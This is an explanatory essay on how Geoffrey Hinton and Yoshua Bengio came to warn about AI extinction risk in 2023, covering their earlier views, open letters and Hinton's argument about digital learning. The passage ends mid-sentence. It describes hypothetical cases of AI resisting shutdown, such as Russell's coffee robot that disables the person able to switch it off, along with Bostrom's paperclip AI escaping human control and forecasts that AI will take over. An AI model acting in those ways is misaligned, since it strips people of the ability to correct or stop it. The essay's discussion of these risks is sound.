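# Why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds about AI extinction risk in 2023

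## Who Hinton and Bengio are, and what they said about AI risk before 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who helped develop deep learning, the technique behind most artificial intelligence (AI) today. In 2023, both began warning that AI could lead to human extinction, a danger each had previously thought was far off. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun, who had argued against such fears for years and did not join their warnings.

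### Two careers in neural networks

Hinton took his first degree at King's College, Cambridge, and came to AI after psychology and carpentry. He gave up psychology because of a test on small children, which he described to Ford (2018) in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers. The children had to pick the odd one out from a set of coloured shapes, and his model predicted that younger ones would go by colour and older ones by shape. One five-year-old pointed at a red circle and told Hinton that he had painted it the wrong colour. Hinton's model could not explain how the boy had worked out what the task required, seen that the set broke the rule, and blamed the experimenter.

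Hinton went to Edinburgh in 1972 as a graduate student in AI, and said in an oral history for the University of Edinburgh that he has worked on neural networks ever since. His supervisor wanted him to study language with programs that manipulate symbols by logical rules. Most of the field would have agreed with the supervisor, but Hinton refused. He later taught for about three decades at the University of Toronto, where in 2012 a team of his graduate students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the industry's rush into deep learning. He sold a three-person company to Google for $44 million, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, and worked for Google until 2023. In 2024 he won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

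Bengio read some of Hinton's papers around 1985, as a master's student, and described the experience to Ford as love at first sight. He made his career at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, the AI research institute there. He stayed wholly in academia when most leading figures in deep learning took at least part-time posts at companies such as Google and Facebook. He worked on early programs that represented each word as a list of numbers, and on "attention", which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. The programs behind today's chatbots use attention throughout. LeCun had briefly been a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton. In the years when few people believed in neural networks, a Canadian research institute paid for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun to meet and share unpublished ideas. Hinton put the cost at half a million dollars a year.

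The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2019) gave them the award for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that had made deep neural networks a critical part of computing. By then both Hinton and Bengio had been answering questions about the dangers of AI for at least four years.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a stored number that represents its strength. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The units form layers, and "deep" learning is learning with many layers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave Ford the example of a network that sorts photographs. The pixel values go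 in at one end, each layer computes new values from the previous layer's, and at the far end one output should be high if the photograph shows a Dalmatian and a different output should be high if it shows a bowl of cherries.

An untrained network gives useless answers. Training improves them by changing the weights. Suppose the network sees a Dalmatian and gives "Dalmatian" a score of 0.2, where the right score is 1. The gap is the error. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change, starts from the error at the output and goes back through the layers, and it finds for every weight how much the error would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

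new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

It repeats this for millions more photographs. Nobody writes a rule about spots, and whatever the network has learned about Dalmatians is stored in its weights.

A language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next word. The training procedure is the same, but Hinton pointed out to Ford that nobody has to label the data. A photograph of a cat needs a person to attach the label "cat", while the next word in a text is already there to serve as the right answer. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a model of this kind.

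Human-level AI, also known as artificial general intelligence or AGI, would be about as capable as people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would be much more capable. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public, feared a machine that would very competently pursue an objective different from the one people really wanted. He told Ford that he did not expect machines to hate anyone or rebel. In his best-known example, which he calls a cartoon, an AI runs a paperclip factory. The owner is delighted as the AI improves, until it becomes clever enough to see that it could make far more paperclips if people were no longer in charge.

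### Hinton's record, 2015 to 2018

Hinton believed long before 2023 that machines could think. A profile of him in University of Toronto Magazine reports his view that nothing stands in the way of truly intelligent machines, and that they would be smart rather than just seem smart. In May 2015 he predicted that computers would have something like common sense within a decade (*Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence*, The Guardian, 2015). Google was then working on what he called thought vectors, lists of numbers that capture the meaning of a sentence, and he thought these could plausibly lead to natural conversation and leaps of logic. He also thought people would chat with their computers for fun and might grow attached to them. This was a good forecast, since ChatGPT came out seven and a half years later.

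In the same interview, Hinton dismissed a warning from the entrepreneur Elon Musk that something seriously dangerous could happen within five or ten years. He was more scared by what had already happened. He said the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, was "already bugging everything that everybody does", and that better AI would help it do more of the same, which worried him more than autonomous killer robots.

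Hinton was due to speak at the Royal Society in London that Friday. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes what was apparently the same meeting, where Hinton gave the keynote talk and Bostrom also spoke. Afterwards Hinton told a group that included Bostrom that he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and that he was in the camp that is "hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Khatchadourian compared this to J. Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb that when scientists see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it.

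Earlier that day, Bostrom had complained from the stage that people thought either that controlling advanced AI was probably hopeless or that the problem would solve itself. Hinton seems to have been placing himself in the first group when he used the word "hopeless". But when Bostrom asked him what he meant, he talked about governments, so the remark alone does not show that he feared the machines themselves. His next answer comes closer to showing that. Khatchadourian asked whether people could control an AI, and Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He allowed that a baby has some control over its mother because biology has wired her that way, but said there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence".

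In 2015, Hinton already held one of the main premises of his 2023 warning. It did not alarm him then because he guessed that human-level AI would arrive around 2070, fifty-five years later. That guess was late even for the time. In a poll of AI researchers that Bostrom had conducted, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050.

Within days of each other, Hinton gave forecasts of common sense by 2025 and of nothing he would call AI before 2070. His 2018 interview with Ford suggests how the two fitted together. He expected neural networks to become much better than people at some things while staying a good deal worse at others, and he thought reasoning would come late. He also rejected the idea of a single all-purpose machine, like the android Commander Data in *Star Trek*. Ford therefore asked about a narrower target, a machine that could hold a wide-ranging two-hour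 conversation as well as a person. Hinton saw a reasonable probability of this happening in somewhere between 10 and 100 years, and a very small probability of it happening before the end of the next decade.

He added, unprompted, that there was a big probability of something else wiping out humanity within those 100 years. He named two existential threats that he called "much bigger than AI": global nuclear war, and a disgruntled graduate student in a molecular biology lab making a virus that is extremely contagious and lethal and has a very long incubation time. He said people should worry about those, not about ultra-intelligent systems. This is the plainest dismissal of AI risk among Hinton's earlier statements.

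The AI harms that worried him in 2018 were again ones that people would do with it. He wanted the international community to treat weapons that kill without a human decision as it treats chemical weapons, and he was worried about the manipulation of voters. He told Ford that whether the wealth AI created would do any good depended entirely on the social system. He favoured "lots of regulation" but said he was no expert and had little to offer on what it should contain.

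### Bengio's record, 2015 to 2019

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an organization that works on large-scale technological risks, held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico that produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015), a blog post from that spring, lists LeCun, Hinton and Bengio among the signers. Signing a call for safety research did not necessarily imply much alarm. Within weeks, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) quoted Bengio complaining that there were "crazy people out there" who believed the claims of extreme danger and might target researchers like him.

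Bengio gave his fullest early statement a year later, to the journalist Will Knight of MIT Technology Review. When Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked whether people should worry about how quickly AI was advancing, Bengio replied that some people were grossly overestimating the progress. He said the impressive results came from many years of small steps, including mundane ones such as using more data and computing power, and that much more science remained to be done. Knight then asked whether researchers might accidentally unleash a demon, as Musk had put it. Bengio answered that nobody had found a magical recipe, and that journalists and companies liked to promote the story of a lone genius whose sudden idea produces AI.

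Knight then raised the idea that AI could start to improve itself and become hard to control. Bengio answered that people did not build AI that way. He said that a learning machine did improve itself, but very slowly, from millions of examples, and only in very specialized ways, and that nothing in his laboratory resembled a virus that rewrites its own program.

Asked what was missing, he said that machines still learned from labels people had to supply, down to marking which pixels of a street scene showed a pedestrian, and that neither humans nor animals learn that way. He also said that machines did not understand language, and that one would if it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it as reasonably as a person would. He thought deep learning would have to be combined with reasoning and logic, and that neuroscience could help. He used to think the field should call itself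 artificial stupidity because the machines of the day were so dumb.

Knight finally asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences. "Absolutely," said Bengio, but he was not worried about computers taking over the world in the foreseeable future. He was more worried about misuse, meaning bad military uses and very clever advertising that manipulates people, and about the many people who might lose their jobs.

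Nearly all the reasons Bengio gave in the interview concerned how researchers built AI in 2016 and what it could not yet do. He did not argue that a machine cleverer than people would be safe. At the time, in an online discussion of the interview, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, one commenter objected that he had dismissed imminent extinction without addressing whether it might come later. Another, who claimed to be a doctoral student in his laboratory, wrote that Bengio had "moved on this issue". The remark is anonymous, but it is consistent with the change of tone between the two interviews.

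Bengio came into closer contact with AI safety in January 2017, at a conference in Asilomar, California, where the Future of Life Institute gathered researchers who drew up 23 principles for AI. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, he agreed with Conn (2017) that he had not thought about AI safety quite as much before the meeting, and said he had not known the community that worked on it. He found Russell's technical proposals inspiring, but thought most speakers focused on machines that fail to do what their makers meant and said too little about people who would use machines unethically. He signed the principles without liking all of their wording. Under one principle, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals "can be assured to align with human values". Bengio thought "assured" was too strong, because some human values are innate and machine learning might not be able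 to recover them, so perfect alignment might be impossible. This would have been alarming from someone who expected superhuman machines soon, but Bengio raised it as an objection to the wording.

Most of his public work in these years dealt with more immediate harms. He had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons and another aimed at KAIST, a South Korean university that seemed to be moving into such research. KAIST then told the signers that it would avoid military systems without a human in the loop. He told Ford that it was wrong to let machines decide whom to kill or whom to send back to prison, because they had no moral understanding. With colleagues from the social sciences and humanities, he started the discussions that led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018. One of its ten principles is that AI must contribute to a just and equitable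 society. Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* reports a 2019 interview with the journal *Nature* in which he warned about killer drones, surveillance and rulers who would use AI to keep and increase their power. He said that self-regulation was not going to work. That same week, he joined other researchers in asking Amazon to stop selling face-recognition software to police departments.

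Bengio was most dismissive of extinction risk in 2018, when Ford asked him about the warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking. He said he was "not concerned about these things" and that the scenarios did not fit how people built AI. Things might be different in a few decades, he said, but for now it was "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He added that such fears might be distracting from problems governments could act on immediately.

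This view rested on a technical judgement. In the same interview with Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence*, he listed what he thought AI still lacked, beginning with a grasp of cause and effect. He doubted that a computer could learn what words mean by reading large amounts of text, unless something tied the sentences to images or to objects in the world. He borrowed a comparison from LeCun, in which researchers near the top of one hill see more hills behind it, and said it was impossible to tell how many remained. He saw no point in putting a date on human-level AI because "we have no clue", except that it would not come in the next few years.

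### Russell's book and the debate of October 2019

In 2019 Bengio read and evaluated a draft of *Human Compatible*, Russell's book on keeping control of machines more capable than people. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio wrote in August 2023, gives the fullest account of how the book affected him. He writes that it made him more aware of a possible existential risk, and that he understood the argument intellectually. But it did not shake his belief that AI research was, on balance, on a good course. Human-level AI still seemed to him "decades to centuries away", and he kept working on how to give neural networks slow, deliberate reasoning. He has since judged this attitude harshly. People who have changed their minds sometimes misremember what they used to think, but his account can be compared with a document from the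 time.

In October 2019, several of the field's best-known researchers argued online about whether AI might turn on people (The Next Web, 2019). LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in an article, "Don't fear the Terminator", that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Russell replied on Facebook with a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person nearby has a small chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it a desire for power or survival. LeCun answered that one would have to be unbelievably stupid to build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective.

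Bengio more or less mediated the debate, and his own position was somewhere between the two sides. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* contains the full exchange. He wrote that the question was whether people could handle misaligned values. This was not certain, but it seemed reasonable to him to think that they would be able to in the future. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% probability of success and Russell was not, given the stakes. He also worried that a single greedy or foolish person might unleash a dangerous AI whatever precautions everyone else took. He wrote to LeCun that AI systems might one day surpass human intellect in ways that could foil attempts to give them harmless objectives. He thought this was probably not near, but he found it hard "to completely deny that possibility", so he called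 for more research on alignment.

A year earlier he had called all this science fiction, so his view had begun to change three years before ChatGPT. The timing fits his statement that Russell's book had made him more aware of the risk, but doesn't prove that the book was the cause. He also pointed out to LeCun that as machines and organizations gain power, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. Still, he told the others that this was quite different from the Terminator scenarios in the media, and he didn't change his own research.

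### What each of them later reversed

Until at least 2018, Hinton and Bengio both downplayed the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton told people to worry about other things, and Bengio said the subject was a distraction. But both expected people to do serious harm with AI, and Hinton expected this so firmly that in 2015 he sounded gloomier than Bostrom. Neither argued that people would be able to control a superintelligence, but both thought the question could wait.

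The change in Hinton's stated views was therefore narrow. In the spring of 2023, he said "I have suddenly switched my views" about whether AI would be more intelligent than people, and added that it was now very close (Fortune, 2023). He dropped his earlier estimates of how far off this was, which were "no sooner than 2070" in 2015 and 10 to 100 years in 2018. He also changed his ranking of dangers. In late May 2023, his name was at the top of a list of hundreds of experts who declared that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which he had called much bigger threats five years before (Fortune, 2023). He did not need to revise his view of how less intelligent things fare against more intelligent ones, or of what governments do with new technology.

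Bengio changed his mind about more than Hinton did. Like Hinton, he gave up his long timeline, along with the claim that talk of extinction was science fiction and distracted from real problems. In 2023 he also became unsure that his own line of research, which aimed to close the gap between existing AI and human intelligence, was good for the world on balance. He kept his earlier fear of misuse, distrust of companies that regulate themselves, and opposition to autonomous weapons.

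## How their public positions changed during 2023

ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022 and had 100 million monthly users two months later (Mannie, 2023, Global News). By the end of May 2023, Bengio and Hinton had both signed a statement about human extinction. Their steps in between are fairly easy to date, because both men gave interviews and Bengio wrote essays. It is harder to know what they thought before they spoke up, because the evidence is mostly their later recollections.

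### Bengio's first months with ChatGPT

Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. He found odd cases in which it gave incoherent answers, and took them as a sign that it was still far from what he calls system 2, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. But within a month or two he grew increasingly impressed. He began to think that the best systems had largely mastered language and were more or less passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. When OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, he saw progress on reasoning as well.

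All of this comes from the essay Bengio wrote the following August, after his views had changed. He wrote that his concern "gradually grew during the winter and spring 2023" and recalled no single moment when he changed his mind. His blog offers limited support for this account. His first post about slowing AI down comes directly after one titled *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, so he was apparently still publishing on how to improve machine reasoning until shortly before he asked for a pause.

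### Hinton in March

Hinton spoke first, in an interview that CBS News published on 25 March. The reporter, Brook Silva-Braga, asked him the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity" and added that he could laugh the question off. Hinton laughed, put the chance somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and then said it was "not inconceivable".

Several news articles quoted those two words, often without their context. The longer transcript in *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a milder impression. Silva-Braga asked whether it concerned him that AI might take off before people were ready, and Hinton said "It does a bit." He gave nearly the same answer about the danger of systems much smarter than people. He had cut his forecast for general-purpose AI to 20 years or less, but he kept returning to politics. He was not confident that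 Vladimir Putin would use AI in ways that help people, and he thought Putin would use autonomous weapons right away if he had them.

Whoever posted the transcript concluded that Hinton seemed more worried about bad actors than about well-meaning developers losing control, and warned that the interview was not very strong evidence of what he believed. Both points seem right. Apart from giving a shorter forecast, Hinton mostly repeated in March what he had told Bostrom in 2015.

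### The pause letter

Four days later, Bengio took a public position by signing *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that covered all the key developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter did not ask for a halt to AI research in general.

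Bengio signed the open letter on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, though the letter is dated 22 March. Hinton did not sign it, but Elon Musk did. Five years earlier, Bengio had called Musk's warnings science fiction.

The letter raised several worries, including propaganda, job losses, and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", so Bengio's signature alone does not show that he had come to fear extinction. The reasons he gave soon afterwards, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, were mostly about what people would do. He argued that a machine able to pass for a human could help people manipulate public opinion, and that increasingly powerful tools would concentrate power in a few hands. He also said nobody could rule out someone building a dangerous autonomous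 system in the foreseeable future. But he wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and that the likely danger came from people who had bad intentions or did not understand the consequences.

In the same post he asked whether fears about AI were science fiction, and answered by pointing to existing harms, such as discrimination and drones that can kill. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. He wrote that long-term risks mattered but became more uncertain the further off they were, and that the harm to people alive today was more tangible.

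Bengio said that he probably would not have signed the letter a year earlier, and that an "unexpected acceleration" in the technology had changed his mind. At a press conference after the letter's release, he said that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, and in his post he called the hope of slowing the companies down slim. He still thought it was worth starting the discussion.

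### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton, then 75, had left his part-time job at Google. He had spoken to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, the week before. The same day the article appeared, Hinton objected to reporter Cade Metz's implication that he had left in order to criticize Google. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces his correction from Twitter, in which he wrote that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google" and that Google had "acted very responsibly".

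Hinton left Google partly because of his age, as he said himself and as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Other accounts tend to omit this reason. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, wrote that he resigned specifically to share his concerns, and a 2024 article in Noema went further, describing an "epiphany" over GPT-4 that led him to "defect" from Google. The word "epiphany" has some support, since Hinton said that spring that he had suddenly switched his views, but "defect" is an odd choice because he praised Google when he left.

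The Times also reported that Hinton partly regretted his work. He told the paper that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it otherwise. But by October he was telling the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he had no regrets, because of the technology's enormous potential, according to U of T News' *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* (2023).

DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that Hinton told the Times that AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity", but that phrase appears in the pause letter and is probably not his. The report also quotes him as saying that scientists should not expand AI further "until they have understood whether they can control it". This is close to what the letter asked for, but Hinton had not signed it. He explained part of his thinking at an MIT Technology Review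 conference on 3 May, where he said that it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect this to happen, because companies and countries compete. Bengio had much the same doubt but signed the letter.

Hinton spoke very differently at the conference than he had in March. "I'm sounding the alarm," he said. He called AI an existential threat and said it was "quite conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He said digital minds might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". He had no simple solution.

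Hinton's explanation for leaving Google suggests that he felt freer to speak, not that he had changed his mind in those five weeks. He resigned so that he would not have to consider his employer, which he had presumably been doing until then, so the March interview may understate how worried he already was. The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023) gives a further hint. Its reporter met Hinton ten minutes after the Times broke the news. Hinton compared the new systems to aliens who have landed without our quite realizing it, because they speak such good English. He also said that he had been unable to sleep for months. If AI was the reason, his worry had begun well before he resigned, and perhaps before GPT-4.

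Hinton drew the attention of politicians. Early in May he took a call from Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. He also went to Downing Street to talk to a dozen of the British prime minister's advisers, and spoke with the American senator Bernie Sanders.

### The extinction statement

Bengio's focus had shifted by 22 May, when he published *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), a long essay organized into definitions, hypotheses and claims. It defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, and possibly endanger the species. Bengio said that no such system existed yet. He still saw misuse as a danger, and thought the simplest route to a rogue AI was for a genocidal person to build one on purpose. But much of the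 essay concerned the possibility that people might build one unintentionally, which had taken up only a few lines of his explanation of the letter.

Three days later Hinton lectured in Cambridge. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence hosted the event with the university's engineering department and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Leverhulme Centre's announcement, *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), described it as a public lecture on the risks of AI. Hinton argued that digital computers can share what they learn far more efficiently than brains can, so they "may soon be much more intelligent than us" (abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*). The next evening he answered more questions at King's, his old college. In August, Bengio credited the lecture with a clear explanation of why human-level AI would automatically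 lead to superhuman AI.

Hinton and Bengio both signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, released on 30 May. Its single sentence reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Bengio's name comes directly after Hinton's. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, although their own companies were building AI systems.

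The pause letter had contained several paragraphs of demands. This statement contained none, and did not say how likely extinction was or how it might happen. The organizers kept it short so that people who took the most severe risks seriously could say so and see who else did. It is therefore good evidence that by the end of May both men thought extinction a serious enough possibility to rank with nuclear war. Their talks and essays give a more exact account of their views.

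### The "lost" headline

The next day the BBC ran an interview with Bengio under the headline "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work". Other outlets reported on the interview. In *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, Pringle (2023) quoted Bengio as telling the BBC "You could say I feel lost" and adding that one has to keep going and encourage others to think.

Bengio wrote on 12 August that he had never made such a statement, "not to the BBC nor to any other media". The denial is in the first lines of the same essay that describes his reaction to ChatGPT. He remembered telling the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside", especially for someone who had built a career and an identity around bringing something good to society.

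Both versions begin with the same words about an emotional challenge, so they evidently come from the same answer. The dispute is over what Bengio said next. Pringle took the quotation from the BBC and so doesn't independently confirm it. Without the recording, we can't tell whether Bengio's account or the BBC's is right, and a fair quotation of "lost" would mention that he denies saying it. He did not deny having doubts about his work.

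### June to December

Bengio published another essay on 24 June, *FAQ on catastrophic AI risks* (2023), as a dialogue between a sceptic and someone who is worried. He wrote that he wanted to sort out the arguments for himself first, "because I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He had used some of the sceptic's arguments himself, including the comparison with hills behind hills that he had given Ford in 2018. Bengio now granted the point but answered that there might not be another hill. When the sceptic called it a waste of time to guard against machines nobody could yet describe, Bengio replied, "I used to think exactly like this", and gave the shorter forecast that had changed his mind.

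In July Hinton gave a keynote, *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), at a conference of language researchers in Toronto, and Bengio testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Bengio also told David Remnick of The New Yorker Radio Hour that year why he had signed the pause letter. He gave two reasons, that AI could disrupt democracies in the short term and that people could lose control of it in the coming years. Loss of control had been a minor theme when he first explained his signature, and he may have remembered it as a bigger reason because it had since become more important to him. He also told Remnick that "Geoffrey Hinton and I" said the opposite of LeCun, whereas in 2019 he had taken a middle position.

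Bengio's August essay suggests how loss of control became his main concern. He writes that he first decided to sign the letter while thinking mostly about misuse, then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. This is a recollection, but it matches what he published at the time.

On 24 October 2023, Bengio and Hinton were the first two names on *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a joint paper with 22 other experts that called on governments and companies to act. Three days later, Hinton spoke at the University of Toronto, where he advised students to work on AI safety and was blunter about the future than he had been in the spring. He said of AI systems, "My guess is that they will take over," and added that he hoped he was wrong (University of Toronto, *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic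 talk*).

In March, Hinton called the end of humanity "not inconceivable". In early May he said it was "quite conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase, and by October he thought it likely. His departure from Google may explain the change between March and May, but it doesn't easily explain the change between May and October, since he had been free to say what he liked since the beginning of May.

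## Hinton's argument that digital learning beats biological learning

Hinton's main technical reason for alarm in 2023 was that many copies of one neural network can study different things at the same time and then combine what they have learned, which people can't do. He mentioned this idea in interviews when he left Google and gave the full argument in his Cambridge lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence". In the abstract, on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he concludes that large-scale digital computers are "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than brains.

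This reversed a belief Hinton had held for most of his career, that artificial networks would get better as they became more like brains. He says he still believed this until the beginning of 2023.

In a blog post, Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, questioned the lecture's claims about parallel learning and backpropagation. These are the claims most worth questioning, because the rest of the argument is close to standard engineering.

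### Mortal computation

The two paths in the title are two kinds of hardware. A digital computer stores every number as a string of ones and zeros, and it runs its transistors at a high enough voltage that it almost never confuses the two. Two working machines with the same weights and input will therefore give the same output. Engineers wanted this exactness because a program was a list of instructions that every machine had to follow in the same way. Hinton pointed out that a network that learns has no such list, so a designer could give up the exactness and save a great deal of energy.

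An analog machine does this by using the physics of its circuits to do the arithmetic. Suppose a voltage represents the output of one unit, and the weight of a connection is its conductance, meaning how easily current flows through it. The current is then the voltage times the conductance, which is the multiplication the network needs, and currents that meet on a wire add together. A digital chip has to switch many transistors to get the same result.

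No two analog components are quite alike. A learning procedure can work around their quirks, or even exploit them, but the resulting weights work only on that piece of hardware. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies when the hardware does. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes it as computing in which nobody can cleanly separate the software from the hardware. Brains compute this way. A digital model is immortal by comparison, because its owner could restart it from a saved copy of the weights even if a fire destroyed every computer it ran on.

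The immortality of digital systems requires a lot of energy. Bengio estimates that a human brain uses about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 chips of the kind companies used to train language models in 2023 uses around a million watts, more than 80,000 times as much.

That comparison looks different if we measure energy per word read. A cluster that ran for three months would use about as much energy as 700 brains do in thirty years. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told the US Senate that ChatGPT had absorbed in a few months what would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes to read. On those figures the cluster uses less energy per word than a human reader, and still would if its real consumption were several times higher. This measure favors the machine, because the reader's 12 watts also power seeing, walking and everything else a brain does. But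 the brain's energy advantage applies to running one mind, and it shrinks when people can copy the result of one energy-intensive training run as often as they like.

### How copies of a model pool what they learn

Weight sharing is the centre of Hinton's argument, and it is simple enough to follow with one weight. Suppose two copies of a network start out identical, and a certain weight stands at 0.500 in both. One copy reads medical texts, and backpropagation finds that the weight should go up by 0.040. The other reads law, and backpropagation finds that the weight should go down by 0.010. Both copies then change it by the average, which is 0.015, and it becomes 0.515. They do the same for every other weight. The copies are now identical again, and each has moved towards what the other learned without reading any of the other's texts. For N copies the rule is:

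new weight = old weight + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change N) / N

In a BBC interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared chatbots to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. He said this was how chatbots can know "so much more than any one person".

The method only works between copies of the same model, because a given weight has to do the same job in each copy for the average to mean anything. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues on what might follow human-level AI, gives the same condition. No connection in one person's brain corresponds to a particular connection in another's, so there would be nothing to average. Models from two different companies have much the same problem, so they have to exchange data or text instead.

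By 2023, as Bengio noted, developers were already training very large networks in this way. It is less clear how much the method helps. If 1,000 copies each read one page and then average their changes, the result is the same as if one copy had read all 1,000 pages before making a single change. Pooling saves time, but a single machine could learn the same things given enough time.

The saving also shrinks as the number of copies grows. Each copy's proposed change is a noisy estimate of the best change, and the noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many copies. After a certain point, extra copies barely change the step the model takes. They can't compute the next step early, because it depends on the weights that the last step produced. Hinton's picture of 10,000 people also overstates how well the copies share rare facts.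 If only one copy in 1,000 comes across a fact, averaging divides the resulting change by 1,000, and the fact may have to come up many more times before the model retains it.

Even with these limits, the speed-up is enormous. A person has one lifetime and can't study in ten thousand places at once, so they may die before learning something that many copies of a model could learn together.

The argument so far concerns learning from text. Hinton also expects machines to learn from acting in the world, where pooling what the copies learn may be harder. Genewein and colleagues warn that records of what others did aren't always enough for learning to make decisions. For example, a record of a doctor's prescriptions might leave out what the doctor heard through the stethoscope. A model trained on it would learn which drugs doctors give, but might not learn when to give them. Averaging weight changes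 should avoid part of this problem, because each copy calculates its changes from its own actions and their results.

Copying is useful even when the copies learn nothing. Bengio (2024) observed in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a model can afterwards run it as the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers. This advantage requires only that the model be immortal, meaning that its weights can be copied to other hardware. Objections to the pooling claim don't apply, because the copies don't have to share what they learn.

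### What language can carry

People can't copy weights from one brain to another, so they teach. Hinton sees teaching as a slow form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. Given a photograph of a Dalmatian, a large network may assign "Dalmatian" a score of 0.90, "greyhound" 0.06 and "bowl of cherries" 0.00001. A smaller network trained to reproduce all these scores learns both what the animal is and that Dalmatians look much more like greyhounds than like cherries. A human teacher usually gives only the word "Dalmatian". In the Cambridge abstract, Hinton describes a younger analog computer learning by mimicking an older one, and remarks that "education is a slow and painful process".

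Bengio's 2012 paper *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* used language to explain why people learn so much. It described language as a way for people to summarize what others have learned, so that a brain can model more events than it could ever witness. By 2023, he was comparing language with a network cable, and language seemed to carry far less information.

In his June 2023 FAQ, Bengio set the trillions of weights that computers can exchange against the "few bits per second" of language. A more exact figure for speech is 39 bits per second, which comes from a study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. Bengio and his co-authors cited that study in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) when they made the same comparison. Now take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, and a fast data-centre link that carries 400 gigabits per second:

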